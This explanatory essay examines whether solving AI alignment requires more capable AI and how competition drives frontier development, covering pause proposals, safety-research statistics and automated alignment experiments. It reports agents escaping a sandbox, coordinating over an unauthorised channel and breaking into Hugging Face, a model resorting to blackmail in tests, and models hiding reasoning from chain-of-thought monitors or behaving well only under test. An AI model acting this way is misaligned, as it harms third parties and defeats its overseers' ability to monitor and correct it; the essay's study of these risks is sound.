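# Whether solving AI alignment requires more capable AI, and what drives the race to build it

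## The three claims and the terms they use

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also do alignment research, and they have long argued that the two belong together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company exists in large part because its founders thought that safety researchers have to work on the most capable systems, and that this requires an institution with access to large models.

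Critics instead say that a company builds a stronger model because its rivals are building one. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observed that the companies are in a race, although they do not like to describe their work that way in public.

Both sides could be right, because alignment researchers may need stronger models even if companies build them for other reasons.

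### Terms

*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, traces how they have grown. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps. OpenAI's recent models produce new results in mathematics.

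Pachocki tracks this growth with log-perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce the mathematical results about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Those steps look small next to the abilities that came with them, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

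*Alignment* concerns what a model will try to do, which none of the above shows. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Nobody had asked them to attack that target. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that about 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the damage stayed small because the agents' capabilities were limited, and that a more capable group with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

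A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but had long stopped being one by November 2026. Because the term refers to a higher level of capability each year, the same sentence about what "frontier models" are good for can mean different things in different years.

*Recursive self-improvement* is when AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, for example by devising a better method for training the next model. It comes in degrees. Pachocki reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. In what he calls the full form, the entire process would run automatically, without human oversight.

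*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities rise, without stopping development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported a small example. Under an experimental rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. A pause is a stronger measure, in which developers stop training models above some level.

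### Three separate claims

The necessity claim is that nobody can solve alignment without further gains in AI capabilities. The incentive claim is that competition, not the needs of alignment research, determines how fast those gains come. The conditional-slowdown claim is that developers would slow down if they had assurance that their rivals would too. Assurance here means grounds for believing that the rivals are slowing down.

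"Competition" here covers countries as well as companies. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic hopes that democracies will secure a commanding lead over China by that year and so avoid a neck-and-neck race. This motive for speed is unrelated to what alignment researchers need to make progress, and it would remain even if Anthropic had no American competitors.

The necessity claim and the incentive claim can both be true, though people often argue as if they excluded each other. The necessity claim concerns how far capabilities must rise, and the incentive claim concerns what determines how fast they rise. Suppose that alignment researchers must study four more generations of models before they know enough, and that they need two years with each. The necessity claim is then true, and it justifies a new generation every two years. Now suppose that rivalry leads companies to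 produce a generation every six months. The incentive claim is then true as well, and the fourth generation arrives after two years instead of eight, which gives researchers a quarter of the time they need with each.

The other combinations are possible too. A single developer with no rivals might build stronger models only because its alignment researchers could not make progress without them. Or today's models might be enough for alignment research while companies race ahead anyway, which is roughly what many critics believe. Both claims could also be false, if existing models suffice and something other than competition, such as the hoped-for benefits, sets the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he entered the field to speed up medical research. When he explains there why he opposes stopping, he cites the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian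 states building it first, and his belief that people can build it safely, but not the needs of alignment research.

The conditional-slowdown claim does not follow from the incentive claim either. Competition sets the pace of a company that races because it wants to win. But if that company were assured that its rivals were slowing down, it might speed up, because winning would be easier. A company that fears losing more than it wants to win would slow down. The argument for a collective pause assumes companies of the second kind. In a proposal that Fudan University summarised, a laboratory that halts alone falls behind without making anyone much safer, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under verification.

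Developers also don't always wait for assurance before slowing down. In OpenAI's *People Must Remain in Control of the Future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A developer that would slow down whatever its rivals did satisfies the conditional-slowdown claim trivially, so the claim is interesting only for developers whose decision depends on what others do.

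A critic can show that a developer profits from speed without showing that stronger models are useless for alignment research. Even if the developer shows that they are useful, the present speed may not be the right one, and the developer might not keep to it if its rivals disappeared.

The difficulty of alignment and competition between developers can affect the pace of AI development at the same time, and difficulty can slow it as well as speed it up. Under the necessity claim, the difficulty of alignment is a reason to build stronger models. But a developer that cannot tell what its latest model is doing may have to hold the next one back. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman named alignment and "monitorability" (roughly, how well people can observe what a model is doing) as the immediate limits on progress. If he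 is right, hard alignment problems slow capabilities down while competition speeds them up.

### Existing and further capabilities

Much of the dispute depends on the word "further" in the necessity claim. Let F be the capability of today's best model, and let N be the lowest model capability at which alignment research could succeed. "Alignment research needs capable models" means only that N is fairly high. The necessity claim is that N is greater than F. Someone can accept the first statement and reject the second, because F is also high and rises with each new frontier model.

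Developers' statements often support the weaker reading. *Core views on AI safety* contains an argument for working on frontier systems. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety written from inside Anthropic, ties the company's safety work to its "access to frontier technology", and lists too little computing power, a failed training run and a missed change in methods as threats to that access. These are reasons for one company to keep up with the frontier, but not obviously reasons to advance it. If every developer stopped at today's level, Anthropic would still have access to frontier models, and its researchers could keep studying them. On this argument, a company needs to keep building because other companies do, so a premise that seemed to be about research depends on the incentive claim.

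A better argument for the necessity claim is that researchers cannot fix dangerous behaviour they have never observed, and if abilities appear at thresholds nobody can predict, the dangerous behaviour that comes with them may too. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. He also expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to work less well on such models, which will more often recognise when they are being tested. It seems plausible that some of these problems will only become visible in the models that have them.

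But this argument depends on what "solving alignment" covers. If it means aligning existing models, surprises in the next generation don't matter. If it means aligning every system that anyone will ever build, N may well exceed F, and may continue to however far F rises. The necessity claim is strongest if somebody will build the stronger systems anyway. Pachocki proposes that developers, rather than press on to find out, stop at a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a specified milestone. He must therefore think that people can make at least some of the necessary progress before crossing that limit.

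### The 2023 pause letter

The choice between working with existing AI capabilities and developing further ones was already central to the first widely signed call for a slowdown, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published this open letter on 22 March 2023, two weeks after *Core views on AI safety* appeared. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. By 5 May, the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

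The letter takes a position on each of the three claims, sometimes only by implication. It describes the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", which is the incentive claim. It calls for a pause that is verifiable and includes all key actors, which allows for the possibility that no laboratory would stop without assurance. It proposes that researchers spend the pause making existing state-of-the-art systems more interpretable, robust and aligned, which presupposes that useful alignment work was possible at the level of GPT-4.

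The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit growth in the computing power they use to create new models. They replied that this point had come. At least on paper, then, OpenAI and its critics disagreed more about when a collective limit would make sense than about whether one ever could.

Amodei thinks the letter came too early. In September 2026 he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, so studying them to learn about alignment risks was, he said, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the notation above, N was still greater than F. He now calls the current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight, and he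 believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a considerable concession from the head of a company founded on the need for frontier research. Amodei no longer thinks researchers must wait for stronger models before more time is useful. But the concession is limited, because greatly reducing a risk is not the same as solving alignment, and he still wants capabilities to rise, only more slowly. His judgement about 2023 is disputable because it rests on an analogy, and the people who wrote the letter would presumably say that there was plenty to learn from GPT-4.

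### The actors and the chronology

The five American developers that appear throughout the debate are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) lists the four besides OpenAI as examples of rivals that would have to agree to Pachocki's proposed common limit. Chinese developers matter as well. Early in 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them.

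The governments of the United States and China can restrain their own developers, but each also has an interest in staying ahead of the other. Outside the companies, the Future of Life Institute campaigns for prohibitions, and researchers at the AI Futures Project work on the details of slower development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American companies should slow down first, partly because Chinese companies would then have less capable models to copy. Some critics are also developers. Musk, who runs a frontier developer, signed the 2023 letter, and Amodei was one of 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

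After the 2023 letter, developers trained far stronger models. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a second appeal, for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is scientific consensus that it can be safe. The break-in at Hugging Face and the employees' statement both came in July 2026. In September, as Exame recounts, Pachocki called for extreme caution and OpenAI dropped the release of a model that had done worse in safety tests, while Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Pachocki proposed a common limit on 22 November. Eight days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until at least January, and Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI should surpass people, though they still held that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

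## Whether alignment can only be studied on highly capable models

One reason developers give for building stronger models is that alignment researchers need them as objects of study. Someone who wants to find out why models deceive people needs a model that deceives people. In steps, the argument is:

1. Some alignment failures, such as deception or behaving well only under test, appear only in models above a certain level of capability.
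2. Researchers cannot study a failure in models that do not show it.
3. The failures that matter most appear only in models at the frontier.
4. Alignment research therefore needs frontier models.

To conclude from this that solving alignment requires more capable AI, a developer must also claim that some of these failures will appear only in models stronger than any that exist today.

Capable models can almost certainly fail in ways that weaker ones can't. To deceive a tester, a model must have some idea of what the tester believes and what would maintain that belief. To behave well only under test, it must detect that it is being tested. Amodei made the same point when he compared the 2023 models to bacteria. It is less clear that researchers must wait for such failures to appear on their own, or that the failures will appear only in frontier models.

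### The 2023 statements

Sam Altman gave a short version of the argument on 24 February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) He called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also wanted to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, so that developers would less often have only one chance to get things right.

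This is a report of experience more than an argument that highly capable models are necessary. A company whose researchers can use its best models would probably find that its best safety work came from those models, even if older ones would have worked too. Altman also said that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress, so he did not think building stronger models was enough.

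Anthropic published a fuller argument twelve days later, in *Core views on AI safety*. It starts from the view that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. AI researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds, for example, that neural networks might fail to learn because training would get stuck at poor solutions. That worry turned out to matter little, while the ease with which slightly altered inputs fool a network came as a surprise. Anthropic granted that a commitment to experiment does not by itself require frontier models, because researchers can experiment on small ones. It gave four reasons why small ones would not be enough:

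- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and researchers can hardly make progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Two examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
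- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of it, which probably has to come from large models.

Some of these reasons for continuing to scale up are weaker than they look. Constitutional AI needs a model above some size, but Anthropic already had one. Researchers need models of many sizes to learn how methods change with size, but most of those models are behind the frontier. Only the concern about near-human systems and the need for evidence of danger are reasons to build more capable models, and acting on them means building the kind of system that originally worried Anthropic.

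Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which shows that a developer can study a frontier model without selling it. Anthropic also argued that outsiders' access is too limited. Someone who can only send prompts to a model over the internet can't examine its internal workings or retrain it, so on this view a safety laboratory has to develop models itself.

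In *Anthropic*, reading notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it does not discuss incentives, even though founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. This objection concerns the incentive claim and does not address the research argument.

Pachocki (2026) gives a more recent version of this argument in *An Alien Mind*, writing that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. If developers reward only the outcome and not the steps, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions when writing them. There was little to monitor until models could reason at length in writing, so in this case a capability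 gain did make a safety method possible.

But Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Later advances are therefore weakening a method that an earlier advance made possible. If some safety methods work best within a certain range of capability, researchers have a reason to want developers to reach that range and then stay there for a while.

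### Producing failures on purpose

Anthropic's 2023 plans suggest that researchers can study a failure before it appears. To anticipate deception and strategic planning in large models, the company proposed deliberately training these traits into small models that were too weak to do harm. Researchers would then measure how the tendencies changed with model size and, in the best case, predict when they would emerge. Weak models are preferable to strong ones for this kind of experiment, and Anthropic said it did not plan to run it on models capable of serious harm.

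Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, had already described the limits of this approach in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Researchers would have to predict which failures will appear later, produce all of them early, and find remedies that still work when the failures arise naturally in stronger systems. He thought this sounded hard. His rough guess, in the absence of other information, was that deliberately looking more aligned than it is would be about the median failure in the order a system's failures appear. In that case, about half of the alignment problems of a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) would first appear after systems have begun to deceive their developers. He presents this as a guess from ignorance, but it explains why a list of failures produced in the laboratory might have large gaps.

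Stronger models in real use can fill some of those gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents with a new model built for long tasks. The company paused internal use and turned the failures into tests, and it found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is some evidence for the study-object argument because the useful failures came from a new model doing real work.

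### What 521 pieces of safety research required

In a 2026 forum post, an analyst tried to test the argument using 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety, published from 2019 to 2025 and taken from three annual reviews of the field. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how strongly each work's central result depended on frontier capabilities. For each work, the model received the text, the publication date, the AI models the researchers had used, and information about the most capable language model of the time. It found too little evidence to score 44 works, which left 477.

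| Score | Meaning | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result does not depend on experiments with AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were sufficient | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models materially helped, but the central finding or method also holds below the frontier | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | Only frontier capabilities, behaviour or access could establish the result | 13 | 2.7% |

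64.4% of the works (those that scored 1 or 2) needed no frontier model and got no material help from one. A work did not score a 4 just for using a frontier model, and many more than thirteen of the works used one.

On this scale, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) scored 1 because it consists of definitions and proofs. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) scored 2 because it demonstrated its method on an image classifier and two language models well below the frontier. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested whether AI agents would turn against the company they work for, scored 3. It included the leading models of the day, but DeepSeek-R1, a less capable model, resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials in the main scenario. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which had a model reason through written safety rules before answering,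 scored 4. It showed the method working only in o1, then a frontier model.

On these figures, safety research in general doesn't seem to need the frontier. Someone could still argue that the important papers matter more than the average one and depend more on capable models, and the data partly support this. Among the 96 scored works in the top quarter by citations per year, the share that needed the frontier rises to 7.3%, and the share that stronger models helped rises to 47.9%. This group contains seven of the thirteen frontier-dependent works but only a fifth of all scored works. Even so, 44.8% of the works in this group scored 1 or 2.

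Frontier developers also contributed to 36.3% of the works with known affiliations but 52.0% of the most cited ones. Nine of their works (6.1%) required a frontier model, compared with three of the others (1.1%), though these counts are small. Citations are a poor measure of importance here, because a well-known company can attract them for reasons unrelated to the model it used.

The differences between subfields are larger. All 43 works in theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 works in interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a network. In evaluations and benchmarks, where researchers measure what models do, 62.5% scored 3. Control and monitoring had the highest share of 4s, at 8.9%. Researchers in that subfield design ways to supervise a model they don't trust, and they learn little by testing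 a safeguard on a model too weak to get around it. As the study-object argument predicts, research depends most on capable models when it studies their behaviour, and little when it studies a mechanism or a formal idea.

The evidence gives less support to Anthropic's point about access. Of 330 works with known models, 64.2% used a mixture of open models, whose internals anyone can download, and closed ones. Another 25.8% used only open models, and 1.8% used only a company's internal models. Among the most cited works, 72.0% used a mixture and 12.9% used only open models. Influential researchers mostly seem to have benefited from comparing many models. Some works in the mixed group may also have used internal models, so the 1.8% figure may understate how many works relied on inside access.

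### A yardstick that moves

The scores measure how far each piece of work was from the frontier of its own day, not the minimum capability it required. A score of 2 or 3 means that a model below the frontier would have sufficed in the year of publication, but that same model might have been beyond the frontier a few years earlier. Suppose the frontier stood at 10 in 2021 and 40 in 2025 on some capability scale, and an experiment needs a model at 20. The experiment would count as possible without a frontier model in 2025, even though nobody could have done it in 2021.

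*Agentic Misalignment* did not need a frontier model, but it did depend on recent capability gains. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models it tested, was behind the frontier in 2025 but much more capable than anything that existed in 2021. A 2021 model could hardly have worked as an agent in a company, so if capabilities had stopped rising that year, researchers would have had no such behaviour to observe. The proofs about reward hacking would still have been possible. The scores therefore directly support the claim that most safety research does not need frontier models, but not the separate claim that most of it did not need the capability gains of recent years.

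*Deliberative Alignment* relied on a strong reasoning model, which only a few developers had in December 2024. Within months, DeepSeek-R1 was available for anyone to download. Research that requires a frontier model when it is published may be possible on a widely available model a year later, although someone has to develop the frontier model first.

The changes over time suggest a minimum level of capability, which models passed around 2023. Among works from 2019 to 2022, 88.0% scored 1 or 2. In 2023 the share fell to 61.3%, and since then it has stayed between 61.3% and 64.8%. The share of works that stronger models helped nearly tripled at the same time. The likely cause, which the analyst also proposes, is the arrival of chat models that follow instructions. Until they arrived, much of today's empirical safety research had no suitable models to study. Amodei believes extra time would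 have been of little use in 2023 but would be valuable now, which also fits a threshold, though a later one.

Selection might explain part of the drop. All three reviews date from 2023 or later, so the data include only the older works that reviewers thought worth listing, and those may not be typical of their time.

The scores can't establish the analyst's further conclusion that the minimum capability needed for safety research has stayed the same since 2023. If researchers move to stronger models each year but remain one step behind the frontier, the shares will stay flat even as the research depends on increasingly capable models. Testing the conclusion would require scoring the 2025 works against a fixed standard, such as whether researchers could have done them with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. If most could have been done with that model, that would be strong evidence that further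 gains have not been necessary. The frontier-dependent share did fall, from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, but the later figure represents five of 268 works, so classifying one or two differently would change it noticeably.

The scores themselves may also be inaccurate. The analyst checked only ten by hand and agreed with the AI classifier on five. In each disagreement, one gave a 2 and the other a 3, and the classifier gave the higher score in four of the five. The share of works that stronger models helped may therefore be too high. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the accuracy of that category is unknown. The classifier also scored a random sample of 100 works under three versions of the rubric. The version that leaned towards finding frontier dependence gave 5% of them a 4, and the other two gave none. The finding that frontier dependence is rare in this collection seems fairly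 secure, but the exact size of the middle group seems uncertain.

A bigger problem is that the published record is incomplete. The reviews don't cover unpublished work inside frontier companies, where research that needs the newest models would most likely be. A count of papers also leaves out research that nobody has been able to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look tractable, whereas nobody has made sure that alignment is tractable. Safety researchers presumably also publish on the parts of the problem that their models allow them to study. If a crucial failure has not yet appeared in any model, it will be missing from all 477 works, so the low share of 4s is not evidence about it either way.

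### The first critical attempt

Someone who accepts the study-object argument would conclude from this that developers should build the next model and study it. Yudkowsky agrees that the worst failures may appear only in very capable systems, but he concludes that developers should not build them to find out. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. They argue that researchers can observe a failure and try again before that point, but that a failure after it leaves nobody to learn from it. Alignment methods have to be in place before that point and still work after it, so researchers can never fully test them in the conditions that matter.

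In one analogy, you are thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, a model that can't overpower its developers has a reason to cooperate whatever its aims are, and it loses that reason once it can overpower them.

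Yudkowsky and Soares object to testing a weaker model by making it believe that it could take over, because a model that falls for this is by definition one that people can fool. Being told about a fake weapon is also different from building a real one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead try to read a model's internal states and predict what it would do with real power, but they would need a theory of how those states change as the model grows or designs its successors. The first real test of that theory would again come only after the model was able to take over.

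They argue that even a large amount of evidence from one regime doesn't guarantee success in another. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for everything people could measure, but it fails at speeds close to that of light, and one of the few early hints of this was a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Suppose that aliens had offered Earth great wealth for making a delivery at such speeds, and destruction if it failed. Scientists relying on Newton's mechanics would have had plenty of evidence that they were ready, but they would have been wrong. They don't claim that experiments are worthless, or that engineers never succeed at the first attempt. Designers of space probes sometimes do, with the help of well-understood theories that AI research lacks.

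Let *D* be the lowest capability at which a system could overpower humanity. If some failures appear only at *D* or above, then *N*, the level at which alignment research could succeed by studying them, is at least *D*. Researchers would have to run the dangerous system to learn how to make it safe. For such failures, the study-object argument is self-defeating, because the study it calls for might kill everyone.

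Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI systems exist. It wrote that its role in such scenarios would be to gather evidence and help the world prevent dangerous development. But if the evidence looks reassuring until it is too late, it is hard to see how frontier research would produce a warning in time.

### The reply from gradual change

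Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he says they can still learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the need to succeed on that attempt with an inability to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky did write in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first, so the two disagree about how much of that information will still apply on the critical attempt.

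People who expect gradual change think that most of what researchers learn from current models will apply to more capable ones. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, so it initially withheld GPT-2 to practise caution. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. However, it describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

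An alignment researcher defended the same position in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researcher argued that there will be many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last, and that they will hold real jobs instead of mock ones. A Bob will work as an intern, then as a manager, and perhaps later run a town and then a province. A catastrophe could come without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which the researcher found very unlikely. More probably, failures would grow from one generation to the next, and if disaster came, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

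The break-in at Hugging Face was a large and visible failure well short of catastrophe, as this view predicts. It is weaker evidence for the view's other claim, that developers will learn enough from such failures. Other participants in the same discussion gave reasons to doubt that claim. An AI that plans well and wants power would avoid revealing itself early, so the failures people see may come mainly from systems too careless to be the real danger. Developers can correct every failure they observe and still miss one they cannot observe. And when a developer trains a model until its measured rate of bad behaviour falls, the lower rate looks like progress whether or not the underlying tendency has gone. The alignment researcher replied that a tendency to act covertly would grow gradually and become visible long before AI could take over, because a model would be unlikely to hide its intentions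 for the benefit of a later generation of models. This reply depends on the motives of future systems, about which present evidence is only indirect.

Gradual change can also involve large steps. If each generation is twice as capable as the one before, the first step is from 1 to 2 and the fifth is from 16 to 32. These steps are equal as ratios, but the fifth is sixteen times as large in absolute terms. Nobody knows which measure matters for whether an alignment method will carry over to the next model. A reviewer for Lawfare wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open what will happen before the first superhuman system, and their opponents have not settled that question either.

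If the gradual view is right, it partly supports the necessity claim, because each new model provides evidence about the next that nobody could have obtained earlier. But it supports building in small steps, with enough time at each to learn something. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay arguing that advanced AI is very dangerous, estimated that three years of work on near-human systems, before they became clearly superintelligent, would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. This is a personal judgement, but it shows how much of the optimism depends on having that period.

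One participant in the *Non review* discussion was asked what evidence from current systems might change a sceptic's mind. They wanted developers to reduce failures on alignment tests to nearly zero in their existing models before advancing the frontier. They would also have accepted a complete human explanation of the workings of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download. Neither would have changed their overall view, only their expectations of how well the developers' plans will work.

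## Whether more capable AI is needed to do the alignment research

Developers also want stronger models to do alignment research, as well as to study. Few people can do this research, and they may never find a complete solution by themselves. A capable enough AI system could do much of the work, running as thousands of copies at once. Research done largely by AI systems in this way is called automated alignment research.

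The plan goes roughly like this:

1. Build a model that can do useful alignment research, and confirm that it is not secretly working against its developers.
2. Run many copies of it to work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, while people check the results.
3. Combine the results into an estimate of how likely the successor is to be safe. If the estimate is good enough, put the successor to work.
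4. Repeat with the successor as the researcher, and leave more of the work to AI each time.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (2026), describes the plan as a chain. Agent 0 provides the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal), Agent 1 provides the evidence about Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that if each step is small, the current agent will be able to do the research it requires. But the chain needs a trustworthy Agent 0, and there is no earlier agent to provide evidence about it.

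The necessity claim has a second possible basis, which is that alignment research might need more capability than today's best model has (*N* greater than *F*) because only stronger models could do it.

### From 2022 to the present

The plan took shape at OpenAI in 2022. It came from the worry that people can solve only a tiny part of all possible problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may be beyond them. The more modest goal was to build a "minimal viable product", a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the alignment of its successors.

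OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike and two colleagues, proposed training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. They thought a fairly narrow system with human-level ability in the relevant fields would be enough to do this research. But they wrote that the models of the time were not capable enough, so the plan still required further capability gains.

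OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more computing power. One source said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. The team's breakup is weak evidence about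 whether its plan could work, since it never had the resources for its more ambitious ideas. Leike moved to Anthropic, where researchers have since published the first substantial tests of the plan.

### Two experiments in 2026

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported what happened when they gave an open alignment problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. (Leike was one of the colleagues.) In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

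(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the teacher's score, *s* is the student's score after learning from the teacher, and *c* is the score the student would reach if it learned from correct answers. A result of 0 means the student scores no better than its teacher, and 1 means it scores as well as it would have with correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

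The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics problems but only 0.47 on code, and another helped with mathematics but made the results on code worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the score improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes it as the agents' most effective method. But the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale.

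Anthropic also warned that the result does not mean that frontier models are "general-purpose alignment scientists", because the researchers chose a problem with a single objective score.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain small open models that showed any of ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result.

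Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and the agents tried to close as much of the gap as they could between the original model's score and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark per failure entirely secret.

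The top method for each of the ten failures beat the original model on the secret benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly reduced the failures in open-ended audits, in which another AI system invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

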